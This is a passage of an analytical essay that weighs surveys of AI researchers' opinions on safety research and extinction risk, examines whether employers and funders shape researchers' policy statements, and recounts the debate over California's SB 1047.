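Without other information, the true share could be anywhere from 12 to 94 per cent. The real range is slightly wider because some of the 524 respondents answered only part of the questionnaire. The width of the range depends only on the response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues had eight times as many respondents as Zhang and colleagues, but their lower response rate would make the range about 96 points wide instead of 83.

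These limits assume the worst case, and non-respondents probably differ less from respondents than that. The majority for more safety research would disappear only if fewer than 46 per cent of non-respondents supported it, 22 points below the level among respondents. Several kinds of evidence can show whether a gap that large is likely.

One way to check for non-response bias is to look up the people who didn't respond, as Zhang and colleagues did for 446 of them. Respondents were more often academics (80 per cent, against 68) and doctoral students (33 per cent, against 20), and had fewer citations. If academics were 20 points more likely than everyone else to support safety research, correcting for their overrepresentation would lower the survey's 68 per cent support by only about two points. But this correction works only if academics who ignored the survey think like those who answered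 it, and they may not.

It also helps to keep the subject out of the invitation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few respondents quit when they saw questions about extinction. However, about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left before answering any. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

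AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as the whole group's. That figure therefore can't be the result of worried people rushing to take part, though it might be partly the result of sceptics like Dietterich staying away.

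The most convincing check would be to pick non-respondents at random and pay them enough to answer. If 200 people chosen this way all replied, the uncertainty in Zhang and colleagues' figure would shrink from 83 percentage points to about 12. AI Impacts already paid people $50 and says it could still try larger payments.

Most AI researchers probably do support more safety research, since a 22-point gap would be surprising and several teams using different methods found similar majorities. The exact percentages are much less reliable.

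### More safety research, but no agreement to slow down

In 2023, 70 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed wanted society to give safety research more priority. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17 per cent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Field recruited some respondents through a fellowship on AI safety, but safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample, and academics and industry researchers mostly agreed too.

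On this point the famous signers do speak for most of their colleagues. It is also the easiest point to agree on, for the same reasons the 2015 open letter was easy to sign. More than half of the respondents who read Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, and not what they want, called it a very important problem or one of the field's most important. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

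Seven months after the pause letter, AI Impacts also asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent preferred slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster progress. Only 5 per cent wanted it "much slower". The question did not mention a pause, and a person could want a six-month halt for the largest models without wanting everything to go slowly. Still, the signers who actually wanted to stop seem to have spoken for a minority, as did people who wanted to go as fast as possible. About half of Field's respondents wanted AI to be better at science than the best human scientists soon or as fast as possible, and the rest wanted this later or never.

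### Do 3 per cent of researchers fear extinction, or half?

O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the same team, wrote a public article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

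AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster some decades away, and fake videos every day, may well name fake videos as the greatest worry, and that answer would not show how much the researcher worries about disaster. The 3 per cent also looks less small beside the other answers, since the most common worry, deliberate misuse by criminals and others, came to only 11 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues counted alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment separately from existential risk, and the five categories combined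 could cover up to 12 per cent of answers. Karanam's title therefore claims more than the survey can support. The survey shows that extinction is rarely a researcher's main worry, which is a useful correction to the headlines of 2023.

The higher figures have problems too. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how the probability is split between literal extinction and other disasters. People are also bad at estimating small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction from AI almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents would be so easily swayed, but it has not run the same test on them.

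Surveys that word the question differently get results in between. Grace and colleagues report that 36 per cent of respondents to a survey by Michael and colleagues found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In Field's survey, 43 per cent thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about those risks, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both, a sensible position that none of the famous figures in the debate is known for.

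Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero (Field). Neither view is typical. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 58 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Seniority made little difference to the answers, so the well-known researchers who warn of catastrophe were not expressing a fear particular to eminent researchers.

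Researchers misjudge one another as well. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers agreed with it. Michael and colleagues suggest that conversations within a field and on social media amplify people who are already prominent.

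### Whom do they trust, and what do they feel responsible for?

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and international research bodies scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other companies, and Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. National militaries ranked near the bottom. The organisations researchers trusted most had, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a fairly small role in developing and managing AI. These ratings are from 2019, when OpenAI had just set up a profit-making arm, and may look very different today.

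By 2024, most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 Pew Research Center report, which surveyed 1,013 AI experts and the American public and found that both groups wanted more regulation. These views are very different from the dismissals of the 2010s, although none of these surveys asked the same question about regulation then.

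Researchers also supported limits on their own publishing. In autumn 2019, 59 per cent agreed that institutions should hold a serious discussion of ethics, at least an hour long and with the senior authors present, before publishing work that might do harm. The general idea therefore already had support in the field when NeurIPS announced its impact statements a few months later. Opinions about secrecy depended on what a laboratory withheld. Only 22 per cent thought researchers must always share a trained model, while 84 per cent thought they must always share a general description of their methods. By that standard, OpenAI broke no firm rule when it withheld the full GPT-2 model, but it broke one when it kept GPT-4's training method secret.

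Fifty-eight per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, so these figures are better evidence of what researchers think they ought to do than of what they would do. Still, they show that many researchers in 2019 already considered the use of their work their concern, at least for weapons.

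Two-thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought that "the people who create AI systems" should be responsible for what those systems do. Yet nearly a quarter of the written worries were about what users do, such as misuse, overuse or blind trust. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that researchers believe in a "division of moral labour": scientists answer for their own research, and the rest of society answers for how people use it. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the same survey found that researchers want to involve the public downstream rather than upstream, and disagree with the public about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

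None of these survey teams asked researchers directly whether they should advise governments, campaign for laws, sign open letters or keep out of politics. Field's question was about concern, which a person can feel without voicing it. "The people who create AI systems" could mean engineers or the companies that employ them, and someone who wants companies to pay for harm may still think that lobbying is not a scientist's job. Zhang and colleagues came closest by asking what people would do about a project they opposed, but that question was about confronting an employer, not making law.

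The samples also include few of the industry researchers who now matter most. Over three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and industry researchers who work on products seldom publish at the conferences that Zhang and colleagues sampled. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* come from a group that surveys of published authors mostly miss.

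### Researchers and the public

Researchers and the public differ most clearly about AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with British adults whom the Office for National Statistics surveyed in 2023. Among the researchers, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least equalled its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1 per cent of researchers, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, although those in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

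The two groups were much closer on harm. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three concerns. Researchers may find it easier to be both hopeful and worried about AI. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public.

American adults surveyed in 2018 considered making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" more important than did the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed a year later. The public also trusted the US military about twice as much as researchers working in the country did (1.56 against 0.73), but trusted the United Nations much less than those researchers did. A researcher who tells legislators that "the experts" want international control of AI is therefore asking for something most American voters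 may view with suspicion.

The public has wanted new laws sooner than AI researchers have on at least one question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the public, but only 41 per cent of AI researchers, agreed that governments should regulate now in response to AI systems that have experiences of their own. But 78 per cent of the researchers rejected the option of never passing any regulation.

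*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement in July 2023, though only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the following year. Those who warned of extinction might have had more support among voters than among their colleagues, but the comparison is uncertain because none of the surveys of researchers used the same statement. More than half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

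### Has opinion moved?

The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2019 and 2022, and 70 per cent in 2023. Zhang and colleagues warn that different definitions of safety research may explain part of the increase. In 2016 AI Impacts described it as work aimed mainly at reducing risk, with long-term existential risk among its examples. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators' intentions, which is easier to support.

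But AI Impacts used the original definition again in 2022, surveyed authors from the same two conferences as in 2016, and still got 68 per cent. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, so the 19-point rise has a margin of error of about nine points. The change in opinion is therefore probably real. The rise may understate it, because the question asks how much priority safety research should get relative to the present, and the field was doing more of that research by 2022.

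The 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT came out and before Hinton and Bengio's public warnings, so those events can't have caused the rise. The share hardly grew in the following year. On this question, Hinton and Bengio joined an existing majority.

Researchers in general, by contrast, did not become more afraid of extinction as the best-known among them raised the alarm, even though the field came to expect powerful AI sooner. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, in 2016, 2 per cent in 2019, and 5 per cent again in 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who put the chance at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts had added four publication venues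 to the 2023 survey, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

The newer surveys by O'Donovan and colleagues and by Field can't extend these trends because they used different questions and sampled different people. O'Donovan and colleagues also surveyed their respondents before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out. Even the AI Impacts series cannot show whether individuals changed their minds or new researchers arrived with other views, because that requires questioning the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that does this. In its latest wave, AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public again answered a question from the summer of 2025. But the panel's members give forecasts, which are a poor guide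 to what researchers want from legislatures.

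## How far do employers and funders shape what researchers say about policy?

In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought they wanted to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and that lobbyists were using the fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's reply that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which he called "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory".

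Ng had accused companies, and Hinton answered only for himself. Both could be right, because lobbyists can exploit a warning that the scientist who gave it sincerely believes. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same argument using a story from economics about Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. On this view, sincere campaigners persuade legislators that a danger is urgent, and industry lobbyists then turn the resulting rules to their advantage. Hinton's independence doesn't answer this version of the charge, because it makes him a more convincing campaigner.

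The accusers had interests of their own. Ng had founded the teaching companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, as SiliconANGLE (2023) notes, and LeCun's employer gave its models away. Hinton and Bengio had just joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to VentureBeat. This would have been expensive for the largest developers, so it would have been odd for them to want it.

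Other critics make nearly the opposite charge, that companies and their scientists play down risks to avoid regulation. Others say philanthropists' money drew academics towards existential risk. Someone who accepted all these charges would have to discount almost every researcher in the debate, so it matters how good the evidence is for each.

### Have companies sought strict rules or weak ones?

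Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the industry it is meant to govern. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say that capture requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. Lobbying for a good law is therefore not capture, nor is failed lobbying for a bad one. Ng was describing the classic form, in which established firms seek burdensome rules to keep rivals out. Firms can also capture a regulator by getting rules that are too weak.

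In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most of the experts who worried about regulatory capture feared it would lead to weak regulation or none. Experts discussed companies using regulation against competitors in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One of the two said legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another expert said a large company could gain from regulation by having its existing practices written into law, so that competitors must match them.

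The experts named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which harms policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Researchers are useful to companies in several of these channels. One expert said that companies promote "the builders", engineers who supposedly aren't worried about AI because they understand it, and dismiss outside specialists as out of date. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, with companies trying to define who counts as an expert. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the counts reflect what well-placed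 outsiders noticed. Most of these outsiders did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

Newer work also finds more pressure against rules than for them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. The count is weak evidence of how often each tactic works, because it covers only events that journalists chose to report. Although it opposes a central AI regulator, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules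 to shut out competitors in recent decades.

Some scholars expect companies to get the policies they want by supplying the expertise that officials lack. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. If so, one might expect companies to submit a lot of technical evidence to the public record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to US federal agencies on 40 requests for information and possible AI rules. They used language models to extract every source the comments cited. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

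Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture information through public comments alone. But they counted citations and did not check whether agencies followed them. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly talked about dinners, private meetings and the choice of topic, none of which produces a public comment.

### Political money in 2026

Company leaders' donations in the 2026 US elections were a more direct sign of what they wanted. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and a few executives and investors. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

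Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

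These donations fit Ng's theory poorly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement in 2023. If that was part of a plan to win burdensome rules, it is strange that OpenAI's president was donating to promote light ones three years later. But OpenAI may have changed its plans, and a single national rulebook might also suit a large company. Anthropic fits the theory better, because it warns of danger and supports stricter rules that its own practices may already satisfy, though people who sincerely feared AI would also warn of danger and support stricter rules.

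The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Sledge found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries went to his race. Stan later put the total slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation. After that the industry mostly avoided close races, and only 5 per cent of its direct spending went to contested general elections. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

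Employees did not all follow their leaders' politics. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI workers' political donations favored Anthropic's politics over Brockman's. Donations are better evidence than an opinion poll because donors gave up money and put their names on a public record their managers could read. But donors are self-selected, and colleagues who agreed with Brockman or feared for their jobs may have given nothing. Still, a salary and shares in OpenAI evidently did not dictate these donors' politics.

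### Company money in universities

Many academics, who are supposed to be independent voices, now depend on companies for equipment, grants or their students' future jobs. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far AI research had moved into industry. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying that academics are getting "priced out".

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
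|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time holding the top result on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

In 2021 industry models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI that year, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. These figures show why an academic might struggle to contradict a company, since someone who can't build or inspect a frontier model has to rely on the developer's account of much of what it does. They don't measure what anyone said about policy.

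For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the published CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Their headline percentages exclude the many professors they could not classify. The last column below includes them, first assuming that none had company funding and then assuming that all did.

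| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of those known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had company money than other AI professors. This counts against the idea that companies singled out ethicists, but it doesn't show that ethicists were independent. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted student fellowships, internships and past jobs, 97 per cent of the ethics group had some tie to a company, compared with 88 per cent of AI professors. Among 33 people, that gap is only three professors, and a summer internship ten years ago is a weak reason to doubt somebody.

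The study does not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla rely instead on an analogy to tobacco. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research through a council with eminent scientific advisers, and by 1986 it boasted of nearly 2,600 papers. Its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, and most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Much of that work was good science, but the council did harm by leaving other questions unfunded.

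Abdalla and Abdalla do not say that technology companies intend anything similar, because the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through documents from lawsuits, and no such documents exist for AI. They also concede that large technology companies have probably done more good than harm, and that four elite universities don't represent all of academia. Their most direct evidence is about employees rather than professors. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on some subjects.

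Funders can shift a policy debate by choosing which researchers to support, even if they change no one's views. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs", rather than paying them to change their view. Suppose a hundred professors hold a range of opinions on regulation, and a company funds the twenty who dislike it. Those twenty can hire more students, publish more and travel to more hearings. Policymakers then hear a skewed sample of honest opinions, and asking each professor whether the money influenced them would not reveal the skew.

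### Philanthropy and existential risk

The same reasoning applies to foundations that fear AI. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and then post research on the network's forums. Money helped this community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

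A few donors provide most of the outside funding for AI safety research. The blogger bradleclerc estimates in *Closing the Gap* that this funding totalled $110–130 million in 2024, with about 60 per cent coming from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest source was a fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. These figures are rough, but a researcher who offended both donors would clearly have few other places to apply for funding. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so philanthropic and commercial funding are not fully separate.

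Funders spend very little compared with companies, which limits how much they could have influenced the field as a whole. Their money probably mattered most to young researchers choosing a career and to the new organisations that employed them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, these researchers shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by people who do not share the author's assumptions or funder.

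Philanthropy is a poor explanation for the most famous converts. Hinton and Bengio had long careers and other sources of support, and both cited the new models as their reason. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the backers of LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to work on safe AI, but he had already been warning the public for two years. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community reproduces its ideas, but they don't test whether grants changed anyone's beliefs. That would require comparing people who won grants with similar people who narrowly missed them.

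### People who changed jobs

If employers determine what researchers say, people should start saying different things when they change employers. The best-known cases are mixed.

| Researcher | Employment | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | Doubted human control of AI (2015) | Campaigns on the danger |
| LeCun | Left Meta in 2025 | Rejected warnings of catastrophe | Still rejects them |
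| Ng | Google, then Baidu, then his own companies | Compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars (2015) | Says companies exaggerate it (2023) |
| Bengio | University throughout | "Science fiction" (2018) | Warned the US Senate (2023) |

LeCun and Ng kept their opinions when they changed employers. Bengio's opinions changed while he was with the same employer, and Hinton mainly became more outspoken. So in these four cases, employment seems to have affected what the researchers said more than what they believed.

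Four eminent men are a bad sample. Any of them could easily have found another job, while a junior engineer with unvested shares has much more to lose. People also choose employers who agree with them. A researcher who fears AI may join Anthropic for that reason, and if they later say so, that would not show that Anthropic caused the fear. Sometimes a researcher's opinions lead to their departure, as with Timnit Gebru at Google. Other events can also coincide with a departure. Hinton left within two months of GPT-4's release, so comparing his statements before and after he left can't separate the effect of leaving from the effect of the model.

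A better study would follow many researchers for several years, ask them anonymously what they believe, and record what they say in public. The gap between the two would measure how much they hold back. If the gap narrowed for people who left a company but not for similar colleagues who stayed, the employer would be the likely cause. Nobody has published such a study of AI researchers. The nearest evidence is Field's anonymous survey, in which academics and industry researchers mostly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

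### A suspect motive and a false claim

Showing that a researcher gains from a claim does not show that the claim is false. It changes how much the researcher's word is worth as evidence, and probability theory says by how much:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. The other numbers here are invented for illustration.

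- An independent scientist would give a warning 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent if it were not. The warning triples the odds, and the listener's estimate rises to 25 per cent.
- A scientist whose company profits from alarm would warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 80 per cent if it were not. The estimate rises only to about 11 per cent.
- A scientist whose company profits from silence would warn 30 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 5 per cent if it were not. The estimate rises to 40 per cent.

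The biased warning provides almost no evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below 10 per cent. If Ng's accusation is true, it would be a reason to ignore what some companies say about extinction, but not to think extinction less likely than before they spoke. Similarly, a company's wish to avoid regulation would be a reason to ignore its reassurance, but not to think extinction more likely.

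In practice, it is hard to tell which case applies. Critics have said that AI companies profit from alarm, because it wins them favourable rules or makes their products sound powerful, and that they profit from silence, because it keeps regulators away. A critic who can pick whichever explanation discredits the speaker learns nothing from knowing the speaker's employer. Either explanation needs independent evidence, such as lobbying records, donations or leaked instructions.

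Arguments and data don't depend on their author's motives in the way that testimony does. Whether Hinton is right that digital systems can copy what they learn doesn't depend on who pays him, and anyone can check it. Scientists studying smokers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, more than forty years before litigation exposed why the tobacco companies had funded research. Technology companies also dismiss criticism by pointing to the critic's motives when it suits them. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Google dismissed a watchdog's reports on Google's funding of academics by pointing out that a rival, Oracle, had funded the watchdog. Oracle's funding was a good reason to check the reports carefully, but it did not show that anything in them was wrong.

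## Did researchers' interventions change laws and international agreements?

Politicians like to quote scientists who already agree with them, so a quotation in a speech or a bill is weak evidence that the scientist changed anything. The evidence is stronger when the politician also adopts the scientist's wording or changes position after the scientist speaks. But a lobbyist may have proposed the same wording first, and legislators may have spent a year drafting a law that passes a month after an open letter. Even when all three signs are present, the law might have passed without the scientist.

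California is the best place to apply these tests. In 2024, famous AI researchers argued for and against a bill that the governor then vetoed. One of the bill's opponents went on to help lead a group of experts, and the legislature copied parts of the group's report into a second bill.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that somebody spent over $10 million modifying. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did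 at least $500 million of damage.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the danger and keep test results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The central rule would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

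Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. They would not have been allowed to punish employees who reported dangers to the state. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing that went into the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model at the threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

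### Famous researchers on both sides

On 7 August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The professors stressed that companies would need no licence or permission before training a model and would assess the risks themselves. They added that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. According to the University of Oxford (2024), Russell had made the same comparison in May, when he and other scientists published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks.

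Some investors had called the risks science fiction. The professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This reply only partly works, because companies would have to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers even if no disaster was possible. The professors also claimed authority "as some of the experts who understand these systems most". Their expertise could not settle the matter either, because three of the bill's best-known opponents, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, were also AI experts.

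Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep learning boom, had published her objections in *Fortune* the day before. Li (2024) argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, which nobody can fully predict. She feared that programmers and universities would stop building on open models if the developer could switch them off. She also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

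Her argument about the "kill switch" does not fit the version that passed three weeks later, in which the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. A university that had downloaded a model could have kept using it. Her point about liability is stronger. A company that publishes a model can't recall it, and under the bill it might still have been liable for a catastrophe that the model materially helped someone else cause. This would have worried Meta, LeCun's employer, much more than a start-up, because few start-ups could spend $100 million on training.

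In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought legislators should regulate those products rather than the motor. The AI100 panel had made much the same argument in 2016 against regulating AI in general. The argument works for most misuse, but a developer can test whether a model gives a novice expert help with a biological weapon, and no comparable test exists for a motor. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. Ng was more persuasive about the cost of compliance. Developers found the requirements ambiguous, and he expected them to hire "armies of lawyers", which volunteers who build free software cannot afford.

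Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, lists LeCun among the opponents, who also warned that the bill would concentrate power in a few rich companies and help China. The two sides differed from those in the debate over the 2023 statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the warning about extinction, yet he said in June 2024 that the bill came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. After Wiener made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it.

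About 120 current and former employees of frontier companies disagreed with OpenAI's management. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Their testimony is useful because employees know better than a professor whether such tests are practical. It is weaker evidence on whether the state should forbid a release based on the results.

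Bengio (2024) replied to Li in the magazine that had published her article, expressing "enormous respect" for her work and calling the bill a light and measured first step. Kohler and Klaus (2024) argue in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the fight exposed divisions within the AI community. It also meant that politicians on either side could cite an eminent scientist. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with Li. Wiener's office cited Hinton and Bengio, along with a survey in which 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted safety research to have more priority, though a researcher could want that and still dislike the bill.

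Two Democratic members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made the most careful use of research. They cited testimony by Emily Bender, a paper that Deborah Raji co-wrote on problems in AI safety, and a study disputing that language models gain abilities suddenly. They concluded that the standards and tests needed to carry out SB 1047 were too underdeveloped for such a restrictive law. This is a serious objection to banning a release because of a test result, but a much weaker one to making companies publish their results. Lofgren and Eshoo also praised the bill's reporting rules and whistleblower protections.

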